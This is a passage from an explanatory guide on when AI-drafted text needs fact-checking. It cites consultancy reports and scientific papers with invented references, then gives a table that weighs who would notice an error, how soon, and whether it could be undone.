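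Checking references costs little compared with a contract of that size. At five minutes each, a junior employee could look up 100 of them in little more than a day. The department said the corrections didn't change the report's recommendations, so the invented references may have done no harm to anyone on benefits. But the people a bad recommendation would have harmed were the least likely to read the footnotes, and the error was discovered only because a specialist outside the department read them.

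*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes another such report, written for a Canadian province on its shortage of nurses and doctors, which attributed several fake studies to real researchers. In October 2026, Western Australia asked Deloitte for money back over a report on universities that had wrong sums as well as fake references (Stanciuc, 2026, in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Wrong sums are more worrying, because anyone can search for a missing paper but few readers can redo a consultant's calculations.

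A published error can also spread to researchers who have never used a model, for example when they copy an invented reference from a paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations in papers from 2025 were invented, and finds that checks by journals and preprint sites catch only a fraction of them.

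### Questions to ask before sending it

A writer rarely knows the percentages in these calculations, but she can usually say who would notice an error, how soon, how much harm it would have done by then, and whether anyone could undo it.

| Draft | Who would notice, and when | Cost by then | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party invitation | A guest, within days | A few messages | Yes |
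| Short story | The writer, on reading it | Nothing | Yes |
| Worksheet with an answer key | A teacher in class, or nobody | Pupils learn something false | Mostly, if someone notices before the exam |
| Description of a lamp | A customer, on delivery | A refund | Yes |
| Description of a snack bar | A customer with an allergy, on eating it | Possibly a life | No |
| Letter refusing a benefit | The applicant, perhaps after the deadline to appeal | Months of income | Sometimes |
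| Legal brief | The other side or the judge, weeks later | The client's credibility or case | In part |

A quick read of a model's draft is enough if the writer or the first reader would notice an error immediately and could fix it easily. If a stranger would notice the error only after the text had gone out, the writer should first check every factual statement against a source, including quotations and sums. The writer should also ask what the draft leaves out, since omissions are as hard to notice in a draft as in a summary.

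A writer shouldn't take critical facts from a model if nobody is likely to notice an error in time or the damage would be permanent. An official drafting a letter can leave a gap for the appeal deadline and copy it from the rules herself. A lawyer can give the model a list of cases she has already read and use a simple program to reject any citation that isn't on the list. Her professional duties still require her to check how the draft describes those cases. If a writer can neither supply nor check the critical facts, someone more qualified should write the text.

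The answers to these questions can change even if the text doesn't. A teacher may notice a mistake in her own worksheet during the lesson, but if she posts the worksheet online, other teachers may use it for years. A short story needs no fact-checking unless its villain has the name and job of a real person. The writer and anyone who forwards the draft have to ask the questions again whenever it gets a new reader or a new purpose.
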